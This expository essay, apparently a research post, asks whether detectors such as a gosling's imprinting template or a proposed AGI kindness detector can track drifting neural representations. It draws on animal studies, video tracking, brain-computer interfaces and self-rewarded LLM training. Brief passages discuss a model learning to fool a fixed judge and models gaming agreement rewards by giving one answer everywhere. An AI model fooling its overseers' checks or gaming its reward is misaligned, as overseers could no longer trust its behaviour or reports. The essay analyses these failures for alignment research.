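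Imprinting gets harder with age. In *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, four-day-old chicks approached a moving object less than one-day-olds did and showed a weaker preference for it afterwards. But Bolhuis cites an experiment in which a stimulus that chicks could both see and hear could still induce following ten days after hatching. He suggests that the sensitive period ends largely because of imprinting itself, since a chick attached to one object avoids others and gets little chance to learn about them. The ability to learn may therefore outlast the sensitive period, as McCabe also argues.

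Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, tracked chicks continuously for six days as they lived between two screens. After three days with one object, chicks spent 69% of their time near it over the next three days of testing, with no sign of decline. One day with a blue object was also enough for a lasting preference, but when the object was green, a colour that chicks find less attractive, the preference had gone by the fourth day, although the object was still on display. Another group saw one object for a day and a second for two days, then spent 63% of their time near the second when both were available, though more than half of the chicks had no significant individual preference.

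The weak version of Lorenz's claim has more support. Bolhuis and Bateson exposed chicks to one object for three days, a second for three days, and then both together for three days. When the objects differed in colour, shape and pattern, the chicks went back to preferring the first. When they differed only in colour, the chicks' preference shifted back towards the first, but they ended up with no clear preference. The chicks had evidently retained some memory of the first object after three days with the second.

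Bateson proposes that a large recognition memory competes for control of a smaller system that directs behaviour, and that links between the two weaken with disuse but can recover. On this account, a chick could keep a frozen detector for its first object and still follow a second one. The experiments therefore don't rule out Byrnes's frozen assessor, but they show that it can't permanently determine what a chick follows. They also count against the 95% rule as a description of chicks, because a single template that had moved to the second object would have kept nothing of the first.

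These birds could not avoid the second object. *Imprinting and Attachment* explains that forced contact can wear down a bird's avoidance of novelty until it forms a new preference, and warns that laboratory results can seriously mislead about behavior in the wild. A gosling that can stay with its mother is rarely forced into such contact.

A detector may also freeze too early. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes recordings from the part of the chick forebrain that stores the imprinting memory. The number of neurons responding to the imprinted object rose, fell, and rose again to about three times the original level a day after training began. If a mother detector reads a code that is still settling like this, freezing after a few hours would leave it with an unfinished version.

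### Keeping the first template as a reference

Engineers who track objects in video face the same choice between freezing and updating. In the basic method, a computer crops the object from the first frame as a template, then searches each later frame for the region that differs least from it. In *The Template Update Problem*, first published in 2003, Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker compared three ways of handling changes in the object's appearance, using a 972-frame video of a car.

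The first strategy was never to update the template. It became out of date, and the tracker lost the car after frame 312. The second was to replace the template in every frame with whatever the tracker had just found. Each replacement was slightly misplaced, the errors accumulated, and by about frame 200 the template had slid off the car. On this video, constant updating failed sooner than no updating. Its failure was also harder to notice, because in a separate test the search often still settled on a match, though never in the right place.

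The third method updates the template but keeps the first one as a reference. The tracker finds a position p using the current template. Starting from there, it searches again using the first template and gets a corrected position p\*. The rule is then:

- If p and p\* differ by no more than a small amount ε, cut the new template from the frame at p\*.
- Otherwise, keep the current template.

This method followed the car through the whole video. The computer searches only near its starting point and can get stuck on a poor match, so the method begins with the current template, which closely resembles the latest frame, to get near the right place. It then uses the first template to make the final adjustment. With a perfect search, the result would be the same as using the first template alone.

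This method still depends on the first template. If the car changed so much that the first template no longer matched it anywhere nearby, the two positions would disagree and the updates would stop, leaving the tracker with a frozen template again, though a more recent one. Some vision models that adapt themselves to new images return to their original weights for a similar reason.

Realigning to the first template poses a further problem for the gosling, because that template is a set of weights on neurons, and after enough drift those neurons encode other things. Realigning would then return the detector to a pattern that no longer stands for the mother. This doesn't happen with the car, whose first template is a picture that means the same thing in frame 900 as in frame 1. The method would suit a gosling whose mother changes while its neural code stays the same, or one that stores its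 reference in a part of the brain that doesn't drift.

### How often a check is needed

In the toy model, we can calculate how often a frozen detector needs an outside check. Suppose each check resets the template exactly to the mother's current representation, and the template then stays still until the next check. The interval between checks is the largest error we will accept divided by the speed of drift.

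| Largest error allowed | Average share of appearances detected | Interval at 0.01° per input | Interval at 0.017° per input | Interval at 0.1° per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 70% | 3,000 inputs | 1,800 inputs | 300 inputs |
| 45° | 62% | 4,500 inputs | 2,600 inputs | 450 inputs |
| 60° | 51% | 6,000 inputs | 3,500 inputs | 600 inputs |

At 0.01°, the 95% rule caught 72% of the mother's appearances without any checks, and the frozen detector needs a check every 3,000 inputs to do about as well. At 0.017°, the 95% rule with η = 0.01 stops detecting the mother entirely, while the frozen detector still catches 70% of her appearances with a check every 1,800 inputs.

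Real checks would be inexact because each view of the mother is noisy. If an innate circuit confirms 100 views and the detector averages them, the new template is still about 14° off. For a limit of 30°, this error shortens the interval by only about a tenth. Roughly one input in 28 must then be a confirmed view at 0.01° of drift, but at 0.1° more than a quarter must be, so the detector is hardly working independently.

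Retraining between checks can make the checks more urgent. In the flock where a second goose looks 60° different from the mother and appears three times as often, the 95% rule with η = 0.01 and no drift moves the template halfway to the second goose in about 1,200 inputs. A check has to come well before then. A frozen detector in the same flock would sometimes fire for the wrong goose, but its template would never move towards her. Whether to retrain between checks therefore depends on whether drift or lookalikes are the greater danger.

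### When the check itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the outside signal correctly identifies the mother. Byrnes's innate circuit also accepts boots and boxes, and the resulting error depends on how often they appear. If a tenth of the confirmed views showed a boot whose representation was as strong as the mother's and at right angles to it, the average would be only about 6° away from the mother's representation.

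Other geese cause much larger errors. If the circuit confirms every goose, and the second goose appears three times as often as the mother, the average of the confirmed views lies 46° from the mother and only 14° from the other goose. At a drift of 0.01° per input, a frozen detector would take 4,600 inputs to reach the same 46° error. In this flock, a check that confirms every goose would therefore do more harm than a long period with no check.

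Byrnes's design avoids this through timing. The crude circuit trains the detector only in the first hours, when the mother is probably the only candidate. *Imprinting and Attachment* notes that chicks and ducklings spend most of the daylight hours of their first day being brooded (kept warm underneath their mothers). Later brooding might provide further checks. McCabe's 2019 review lists warmth and touch among the cues that could guide a young bird towards its parent, and neither depends on the visual code. If a gosling's code drifted no faster than the mouse code in Rule and O'Leary's simulations, where a fixed readout lasted about 10 days, a nightly check would be more than enough. But this is speculation about geese, and imprinting in the laboratory doesn't need warmth.

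An equivalent signal is harder to find for the prosocial assessors that Byrnes's reader wanted in an AGI. Warmth can't confirm that an act was kind, and an innate-style circuit simple enough to escape drift would probably miss most kindness. In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes considered using a fixed judge to keep a continually learning language model in character. He expected that training the model hard to satisfy the judge would lead it to find ways to fool the judge, while gentler training would eventually let it drift too far for small corrections to bring it back. He was also wary of using ground truth, because a model that learned enough from some measure of success might come to pursue that measure ruthlessly and lose its original good character.

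## Whether the representation changes slowly enough to follow

The same amount of drift in a code can be easy or hard to follow, depending on how it is spread over the neurons. The hopeful assumption that the code changes only a little between retrainings therefore doesn't settle whether a detector can follow it.

### Following a code through its correlations

Micou and O'Leary designed a decoder to estimate how well any readout could follow drift without labels. They simulated neurons that encode the direction and strength of a stimulus. Each neuron fires most for its preferred direction, with some random noise. On the first day, the decoder receives the true stimulus along with the activity, so it can learn every neuron's preferred direction. On later days it receives only the activity and must infer how the preferred directions have changed.

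The decoder estimates the neurons' preferences each day from the correlations between neurons. Two neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together, and their expected correlation falls in a known way as their preferences become less similar. The decoder searches for a set of preferences whose expected correlations match the ones observed that day.

Correlations can fix the preferences only relative to one another. Suppose that three neurons prefer 10°, 30° and 80°. If all three turn by 40°, they prefer 50°, 70° and 120°, and every correlation is the same as before. The decoder therefore needs something else to choose between these equally good solutions, and it uses the previous day's estimate. It picks the preferences θ that maximise

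log g(X, θ) + Σ log f(θᵢ, yesterday's estimate of θᵢ)

Here g is the likelihood of the day's activity X given the preferences, and f is the probability that neuron i has drifted from yesterday's estimate to θᵢ. The first term determines how the preferences relate to one another. The second breaks the symmetry by favouring the solution that requires the most probable drift.

The decoder can keep tracking if neurons drift independently, as Micou and O'Leary assume, because independent changes rarely add up to a large shared rotation. But if every neuron's preference rotated by 5° in the same direction overnight, yesterday's estimate would still fit the correlations perfectly, so the decoder wouldn't correct it. After 18 such nights, the decoder would be off by 90°, and the error would not show up in its data.

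### Why sudden jumps are easier to follow

Micou and O'Leary compared gradual drift, in which every neuron's preference shifts slightly each day, with sudden drift, in which a few neurons jump to new random preferences while the rest keep theirs. They matched the two so that a fixed decoder's performance would fall to within 5% of chance in the same number of days. At any given rate of drift and population size, the adaptive decoder followed sudden drift more easily.

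A small shift in a noisy neuron looks like a random fluctuation, but a large jump stands out because the neuron stops firing with its old partners and starts firing with different ones. The decoder can then set aside the neurons that fit yesterday's estimates worst and use the others to work out what the ones it set aside now respond to. The estimates for the other neurons don't change, so they pick up no new errors. Under gradual drift, every estimate has to change every day, and each change can introduce an error.

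With little noise, the decoder was accurate after the first day of gradual or sudden drift. As noise increased, its errors grew more under gradual drift. At very high noise, however, the decoder for sudden drift did worse than one that never updated, because it used an approximate method to decide which neurons had jumped.

Larger populations helped for two reasons. Ten neurons form 45 pairs and 100 neurons form 4,950, so the number of correlations grows much faster than the number of preferences to estimate. A larger population also makes old mistakes easier to correct. The decoder treats a neuron with a badly wrong estimate like one that has just jumped, so the estimate may improve on a later day. This redundancy helps the decoder more when drift is sudden.

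Errors still compounded, since each day's estimate started from the previous day's. The adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance, but it eventually got worse too. Micou and O'Leary treat the adaptive decoder as a best case that biological mechanisms could not exceed. It relies on approximations, so this limit isn't strict, but its decline is still a reason to doubt that a readout could follow a code like this forever.

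In Rule and O'Leary's self-healing codes, by contrast, the kind of drift made little difference, probably because their Hebbian readout has no model of how neurons drift and so can't take advantage of jumps. The 95% rule can't either. In the toy model, only the angle between the template and the mother's representation matters, not whether one neuron changed a lot or a hundred changed a little.

To find out whether drift in brains is sudden or gradual, Micou and O'Leary reanalysed the maze recordings from the parietal cortex, along with recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films of natural scenes. They looked at pairs of neurons whose activity was strongly correlated in one session and measured how much of that correlation was new since an earlier session. The typical change should be large even between sessions close together if drift is sudden, but grow with the time between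 sessions if it is gradual.

In the best fit, sudden jumps accounted for 73.6% of the change in the parietal cortex (standard error 7.85 percentage points) and 57.8% in the visual cortex (standard error 8.35 points). These percentages are weights in a fitted curve rather than counts of neurons. The parietal code drifts faster, so the result fits the researchers' hypothesis that fast drift should involve more jumps, which would keep the code readable. But when they resampled the neurons at random, the parietal share was no higher than the visual share 12.7% of the time. They call the comparison preliminary, partly because the mice were doing different tasks.

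### Many small steps instead of one large one

If the mother's representation turned 90° all at once and then stayed still, the toy detector would hardly ever fire for her, so with η = 0.01 it would need about 160,000 inputs to get back to within 30° of her representation. If the representation instead turned at 0.01° per input, the full turn would take only 9,000 inputs, and the template would stay about 14° behind throughout.

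*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves a similar result for classifiers. In the paper's method, gradual self-training, a classifier first learns from correctly labelled examples. When the data shift, it assigns pseudo-labels to a batch of new examples, and a new classifier trains on those labels. The new classifier labels the next batch, and the process repeats.

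Their main theorem assumes that in every period, some linear classifier can separate most of the examples into the two classes with a margin, a gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. It also assumes that the examples in each class move by less than this margin from one period to the next, and that each class's share of the examples stays the same. An example outside the margin therefore can't cross the boundary in one step, so the old classifier still labels it correctly. The new classifier then restores the margin before the next shift. If the classes are perfectly separable and data is unlimited, the error stays at zero over any number of steps.

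A single large shift can put every example on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Kumar and colleagues constructed a three-period case in which the original classifier is perfect in the first period and always wrong in the third. Retraining it on its own labels from the third period doesn't help, because all of those labels are wrong.

If the classifier starts with some errors, they can multiply. Let ρ be the size of the shift and 1/R the margin. After one step,

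new loss ≤ (2 / (1 − ρR)) × old loss + α\* + sampling error

where the loss counts both mistakes and examples too close to the boundary, and α\* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach. The sampling error shrinks as the batch gets larger. The factor in front of the old loss is always at least 2, and it is 4 if the shift is half the margin. Even at a factor of 2, a loss of 0.1% could pass 50% in nine steps. This isn't just a weakness of the proof, since Kumar and colleagues found examples in which the loss really does grow exponentially with unlimited data.

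The paper has a much better result for data like the toy model's, where each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud around its own centre. If the classifier starts within about 14° of the best direction, and that direction then turns by no more than about 14° per step, retraining recovers the best direction exactly each time, so initial errors disappear instead of multiplying. But this requires unlimited data and a learning algorithm that finds the best solution near the old one, and the paper does not prove that self-training would find it.

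Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying. If there are T steps with n examples in each, and Δ is the average distance between the data in successive periods, the final error is at most

starting error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

O and Õ both leave out constants, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors. The product TΔ is the total length of the path, so by this measure a code that wanders is harder to follow than one that goes straight to the same end point. Because of the other terms, there is a best number of steps. In experiments on four datasets, the final error first fell and then rose as the researchers divided the same change into more steps.

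This bound limits how much harm retraining can do, but it doesn't show that retraining is better than leaving the classifier unchanged. Wang and colleagues also prove that the error of any one classifier changes between two periods by at most a multiple of the distance between them, so a classifier that never updates also has a bound of starting error + O(TΔ).

The experiments are more convincing on this point. Kumar and colleagues trained one network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55–60°. They trained another to classify gender in American high school portraits from 1905–1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969–1973. The table shows the accuracy on the final images.

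| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all later images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

A newer method in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reaches 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits. It still depends on intermediate steps, and removing them caused the largest loss of accuracy on the digits.

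When Kumar and colleagues trained the network on its own probabilities instead of definite labels, its accuracy on the digits fell from 83.8% to 44.1%. A network trained this way has little error to learn from, like a predictor in Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode. Byrnes's rule therefore has to raise 95% to 100% in order to follow anything.

The second finding was that accuracy fell to 45.8% without regularisation, which limits how freely the network can fit its labels. A classifier with no such limits can become more confident by enlarging its weights, without changing any of its decisions. The toy rule prevents this by keeping the template's length fixed, so the template can change only by turning.

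Step-by-step training can fail even when the data as a whole changes gradually. In another experiment, each new batch contained a few more strongly rotated digits and a few fewer upright ones, but none at intermediate angles. Step-by-step training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as training on the final images alone. This is compatible with Micou and O'Leary's result that jumps are easier to follow, because in their simulation only a few neurons jump, which changes the pattern for any one stimulus only slightly. In the digit experiment, the images themselves jump a long way. A gosling would have the same problem if its brain switched to a completely different pattern for its mother, at first on a few occasions and then more and more often.

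### Brain-computer interfaces that recalibrate themselves

A brain-computer interface lets a person with paralysis control a computer through electrodes that record brain activity. A decoder translates the activity into cursor movements or text. The recordings change over days and weeks, partly because neurons change and electrodes move or wear out. Users therefore often have to stop what they are doing and follow prompts so that the decoder can learn from movements whose targets are known.

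In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this change in a man known as T5, using 73 sessions recorded over five years. The best decoders for sessions one to two weeks apart typically differed by 71°. Some of this was estimation error, since decoders fitted within the same session differed by about 41°.

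As a rough estimate for the gosling, the toy detector at its top speed of 0.016° per input would need about 4,400 inputs to follow the 71° turn, with the mother present in 440 of them. Over one to two weeks, that is 30 to 60 sightings a day, which seems easy for a gosling that stays close to its mother. The estimate leaves out lookalikes and assumes that her representation keeps turning in one direction. A gosling's code may also drift at a very different speed from T5's.

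Wilson and colleagues recalibrate the decoder without prompts. Their method infers from the cursor's path which target the user was probably aiming for, then retrains the decoder as if that guess were correct, giving more weight to more confident guesses. They compared it with methods that use only neural activity and try to align each new session's patterns with those from an earlier one.

They first tested the methods on pairs of recorded sessions. All of them did reasonably well when the sessions were similar, and all failed when the relevant activity had turned by more than about 90°. They then simulated 60 days of drift. When their method bridged all 60 days in one update, the simulated user took 7.9 seconds on average to reach a target, not much better than the 9.6 seconds with the original decoder. With daily updates, the average was 1.50 seconds, about the same as the 1.54 seconds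 with daily training on the true targets. However, the simulation assumed that drift varied little from day to day, which favours daily updates.

Daily updates didn't work as well for the alignment method that Wilson and colleagues tested. Its users took about twice as long as those with true targets, and some sessions were uncontrollable. When the starting decoder was at least 70° off, more data at best stopped the alignment method from adding new errors, while the method based on inferred targets also removed most of the old ones.

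Their explanation matters for the 95% rule. A user who sees the cursor going the wrong way steers it back, so the path reveals the target even if the decoder is bad. Nobody labels the data, but the user's corrections supply information from outside the decoder. In the recorded sessions, the user could not react to the decoder being tested, so the method lost this advantage. A gosling's detector would have something comparable only if following the wrong bird had consequences that corrected the detector.

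The method also worked for T5 himself over one month, with no retraining on known targets after the first day. It consistently outperformed both the alignment method and a fixed decoder that corrected only for changes in average activity. The fixed decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because T5's neural activity had partly returned to its earlier pattern. Drift can reverse, so a detector that follows it closely may stop recognizing a pattern that later returns.

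For interfaces that produce text, a language model can supply the outside knowledge. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) demonstrated brain-to-text communication over one year using a decoder that retrains on its own output after a language model corrects it. Like Byrnes's innate circuits, the language model doesn't depend on the drifting code. It can repair a garbled word, but it would probably miss a wrong word that made sense in the sentence. A mother detector produces only a series of yes-or-no judgements, which have much less structure to check.

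Other trials have lasted longer or needed no recalibration, but they don't test self-training directly. A review, *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who used six spoken commands to control computer applications for three months without recalibration. His electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. Wilson and colleagues note that such electrodes tend to give more stable but less detailed signals because each one records the summed activity of many thousands of neurons. A detector that read a similarly coarse signal might not need to update, but it might be unable to tell one goose from another.

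In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, another man with ALS used electrodes inside his cortex at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 183,000 sentences. This shows that people can rely on such decoders for a long time, but it isn't evidence for self-training unless the decoder received no correct answers during that time.

Another approach is to measure drift and recalibrate only when necessary. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* introduces a way to measure how much neural activity has changed without knowing what the user intended. Two people used fixed decoders over 142 and 28 days, and the measure correlated with changes in their cursor control at 0.93 and 0.72. A gosling's brain could in principle use such a measure to tell when its detector was becoming unreliable, though not which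 way to correct it.

### Drift in artificial networks

Artificial networks also drift if they keep learning, even when their performance no longer changes. Pashakhanloo, in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traces some of this drift to inputs that the network has learned to ignore. In the simplest case, a network with n inputs and m outputs learns to keep the m directions in which its inputs vary most and to suppress the rest. Many different codes do this equally well. If an input contains both a relevant and an irrelevant part, the learning rule changes the weights slightly, in proportion to the product of the two parts. These small changes gradually move the network from one good code to another.

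If the inputs have a variance of 1 in each relevant direction and a much smaller variance λ in each irrelevant one, the drift rate for an output pattern is approximately

η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

where η is now the network's learning rate. Doubling the irrelevant variance makes drift four times as fast, and doubling the learning rate makes it eight times as fast. The toy detector's tracking speed is only proportional to its own step size. If engineers reduced both the network's learning rate and the detector's step by a factor of ten, drift would slow by a factor of 1,000 and tracking by only ten. In this idealised case at least, slower learning throughout should make the code easier to follow.

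This drift rotates the whole code but preserves the relations within it, and this symmetry causes trouble for Micou and O'Leary's decoder. If the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all relevant directions, the outputs have exactly the same statistics before and after the rotation, so no decoder could detect the rotation by comparing those statistics. A detector has a better chance if its referent produces a distinct, recurring pattern, as the mother does in the toy model.

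A network's representations also drift when it learns new tasks. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image-recognition network on a sequence of tasks and a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks. To prevent forgetting, they mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into the training (experience replay). The recurrent network stayed at least 95% accurate on almost every earlier task, but its activity on the same test trials changed so much that the correlation between the most widely separated stages of training was only 0.59, an angle of about 54°.

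In the image network, later layers, which contain more task-specific features, changed faster than earlier ones. This supports the suspicion that a detector for something abstract, like kindness, would have to track more drift than one for something visual. Images from the same class still formed visible clusters, but the clusters moved and changed shape. The similarities between images were much more stable than the activity patterns for individual images.

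This gives some reason to expect a concept to survive further training, but less reason to expect a detector to keep tracking it if the detector reads a fixed direction in the network's activity. The concept's cluster can remain after that direction stops pointing to it. Si and Qin studied image classes and simple cognitive tasks, so further training might affect the directions for broader concepts in a language model more or less than it did in their study.

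Their networks also had correct answers for the replayed examples, whereas Byrnes's gosling has none. Engineers could provide them for a kindness detector by storing labelled examples, running them through each new version of the system, and refitting the detector to the resulting activity. They would then not need the 95% rule, as long as the stored examples still covered the situations the system encountered.

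The alternative is to stop the representation from drifting. Si and Qin tried this by penalizing any change in the first task's representations. A stronger penalty reduced drift without harming performance on the first task, but it also made the network worse at learning new tasks. They caution that the penalty may have restricted learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a better method might restrict it less. If the trade-off is unavoidable, developers of a rapidly improving AGI would have to give up some of that improvement to keep a fixed kindness detector accurate.

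## Whether confidence remains a guide to correctness

The 95% rule treats a confident guess as a correct one. In the toy model, the rule failed when the template fell far behind or another goose looked too much like the mother. Retraining could change only the template in that model, whereas a neural network that trains itself to be more confident can also change how it encodes its inputs. It may therefore become more confident without recognising things any better. Researchers have studied this in image classifiers and, more recently, in language models that learn from the agreement among their own answers or from their own certainty.

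### Image classifiers that train on their own certainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a classifier is. If it gives a probability p that an image shows the mother and 1 − p that it shows another goose, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction made with confidence p is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.72 bits at 80%, 0.29 bits at 95% and zero at 100%. Entropy minimisation adjusts the network's weights to lower the average entropy on unlabelled images. It resembles the 95% rule without the threshold, because each image pushes the network towards the answer it already favours. The push on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is strongest at a confidence of about 82%. An image at 60%, which the 95% rule would ignore, still pushes a little less than half as hard as one at 82%.

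Lowering the entropy of the classifier's predictions can improve accuracy if the two kinds of image form separate clusters. The classifier is least certain near its boundary, so lowering the entropy tends to move the boundary away from the images and into the gap between clusters. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an older machine learning principle that a boundary should avoid regions where data are dense.

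But the same training can ruin a good classifier. Suppose it gives three images probabilities of 88%, 73% and 27% of showing the mother, and it is right about all three: the first two show her and the third shows another goose. Suppose also that training can change only one constant, which is added to the log-odds for every image. The first two images push the constant up with strengths of 0.21 and 0.20, and the third pushes it down with a strength of 0.20, so it rises. Once it has risen by 1, the third image is at 50%, and from then on all three push it up. The average entropy has by then fallen from 0.74 to 0.60 bits, and it continues towards zero as the classifier becomes certain that every image shows the mother.

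The best-known method of this kind is Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It lowers the entropy of the network's predictions on incoming images by adjusting only the scale and shift settings in the normalisation layers. Like the constant in the example, these settings affect every image. Tent made networks more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs without needing labels for them.

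In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested Tent and its successors on much longer streams of images, in which the corruption gradually changed. Nearly all the methods eventually did worse than a network that had never adapted. The researchers' method, RDumb, resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals, and it matched or beat more elaborate methods. As with the car tracker's first template, resetting works because the inputs keep the same form.

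### Language models that score their own answers

Language models often learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares their final answers with an answer key, and training makes the solutions that match more likely. Self-rewarded training does without the key. Two rewards have received most of the attention:

- With a majority-vote reward, a solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the model's solutions to that problem, and 0 otherwise.
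- With a self-certainty reward, a solution earns more if the model was surer of each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. The reward measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, averaged over the solution. This is the reward in Intuitor, a method from 2025.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions they would later be scored on, using the models' own majority-vote answers in place of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. After training, its typical single answer was more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, so it had done more than learn to repeat that vote. But its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1%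 to 27.7%.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used the same reward and model but trained on larger sets of problems and tested on others. Accuracy roughly doubled by its peak, and early in training it kept pace with that of a model trained on true answers. On the hardest training set (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped.

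This pattern has turned up repeatedly. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on agreement or certainty, varying the batch size, the number of solutions and other settings. Almost every combination eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable under prolonged majority-vote training, but it too collapsed after about 200 steps when trained with self-certainty. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that accuracy rose, but their results cover only the first 20 steps of training.

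| Study | Reward | Model | Gain | Did accuracy later fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 | Not in the main runs, which used small test sets |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy about doubled at its peak | Yes, on the larger training sets |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Matched or beat training on true answers at first | Yes |
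| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Stable at first | Training collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Wilson and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 24 points for single answers on MATH-500 | Not within 20 steps |

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Let p be the share of the model's solutions to one problem that end in the majority answer. He and colleagues show that if the vote stayed fixed and training ran to completion, this share would become

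p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. With β = 1, a majority of 40% would grow to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97% over four such rounds. Real training goes only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes, its share converges to 100% whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the answer that the model initially finds most likely.

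The collapse is worse than a model permanently keeping its first guesses, because the model also loses answers it used to get right. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on whether solutions agree, so a model can get the highest reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Suppose that 8 of its 32 solutions to a hard problem agree and the others all differ. The average reward is 25%. If the model instead ends every solution with "the answer is 1", all 32 agree and the reward is 100%, on this problem and on all the others. Learning that one habit is easier than learning to solve thousands of problems. After the collapse, their model wrote essentially random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

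The damage can be more limited. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models trained by majority vote that put the same kind of self-consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while the reasoning before it remained largely intact. They scored about the same on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after the collapse. Rewarding certainty instead led the model to concentrate its probability on a very small set of tokens.

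A model can also raise other measures of confidence without becoming more correct. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers. If a model is 90% sure of every token, a ten-token solution has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token solution only 0.003%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can be very sure of the next token when it is repeating itself.

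### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority voting worked early in training even though the most common answer was often wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially gave the correct answer to only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its solutions. When that answer was wrong, most of the other solutions were wrong too and correctly received no reward.

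This explains why most of the rewards were correct, but not why the model improved. When the vote is wrong, only wrong solutions earn a reward, so training on that problem alone should make the model worse at it. He and colleagues tested this by training on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Yet when they trained it on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

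*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* attributes this to the way training combines the updates from a batch of problems into one change to the model's weights. In batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage unless the wrong votes in its batch all push the weights in a similar direction.

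Suppose that a batch has B problems and a share ε of the votes are wrong. Let a be the average cosine between the changes that true answers to different problems would cause, and e the average cosine between the errors from different wrong votes. If these errors are about as large as the correct changes, and we ignore any effect on the length of the step, the sideways error m as a fraction of the correct step is given by

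m² = ε(1 + (εB − 1)e) / (1 + (B − 1)a)

Wilson and colleagues measured a at about 0.022 for problems where the majority was right. With 256 problems and 30% of votes wrong, unrelated errors (e = 0) would turn the step by about 12°, and a batch ten times larger would reduce this to 4°. If the errors were as closely aligned as the correct changes (e = 0.022), the larger batch would reduce the angle only from 19° to 17°, because the errors would add up almost as fast as the correct changes. This is also why a second goose could capture the toy detector but white noise could not.

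The researchers found that errors from majority votes were no more aligned than errors from random rewards. On five models at the start of training, the average change from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the change from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly flipping 20% of the true rewards also left the direction unchanged. When they instead flipped 20% by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine with the correct direction fell to 0.29. At 30%, the change pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

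Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 on this measure, or 0.97 after correcting for solution length, compared with 1.00 for majority vote. Intuitor's reward favours confident solutions on every problem, so its errors have more in common than those of majority vote. This could be one reason self-certainty was the less stable reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the two studies used different models.

The model could also improve on problems it had not trained on. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change by chance if the answers were sampled again.

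But majority-vote training fell behind training on true answers. On the full MATH-500 set, the model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of problems before training. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority votes and 84.5% with true answers. The errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. The researchers did not follow training to a collapse. If a model began giving the same answer to every problem, its errors would no longer be scattered, and larger batches could not average them out.

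### What delays the collapse

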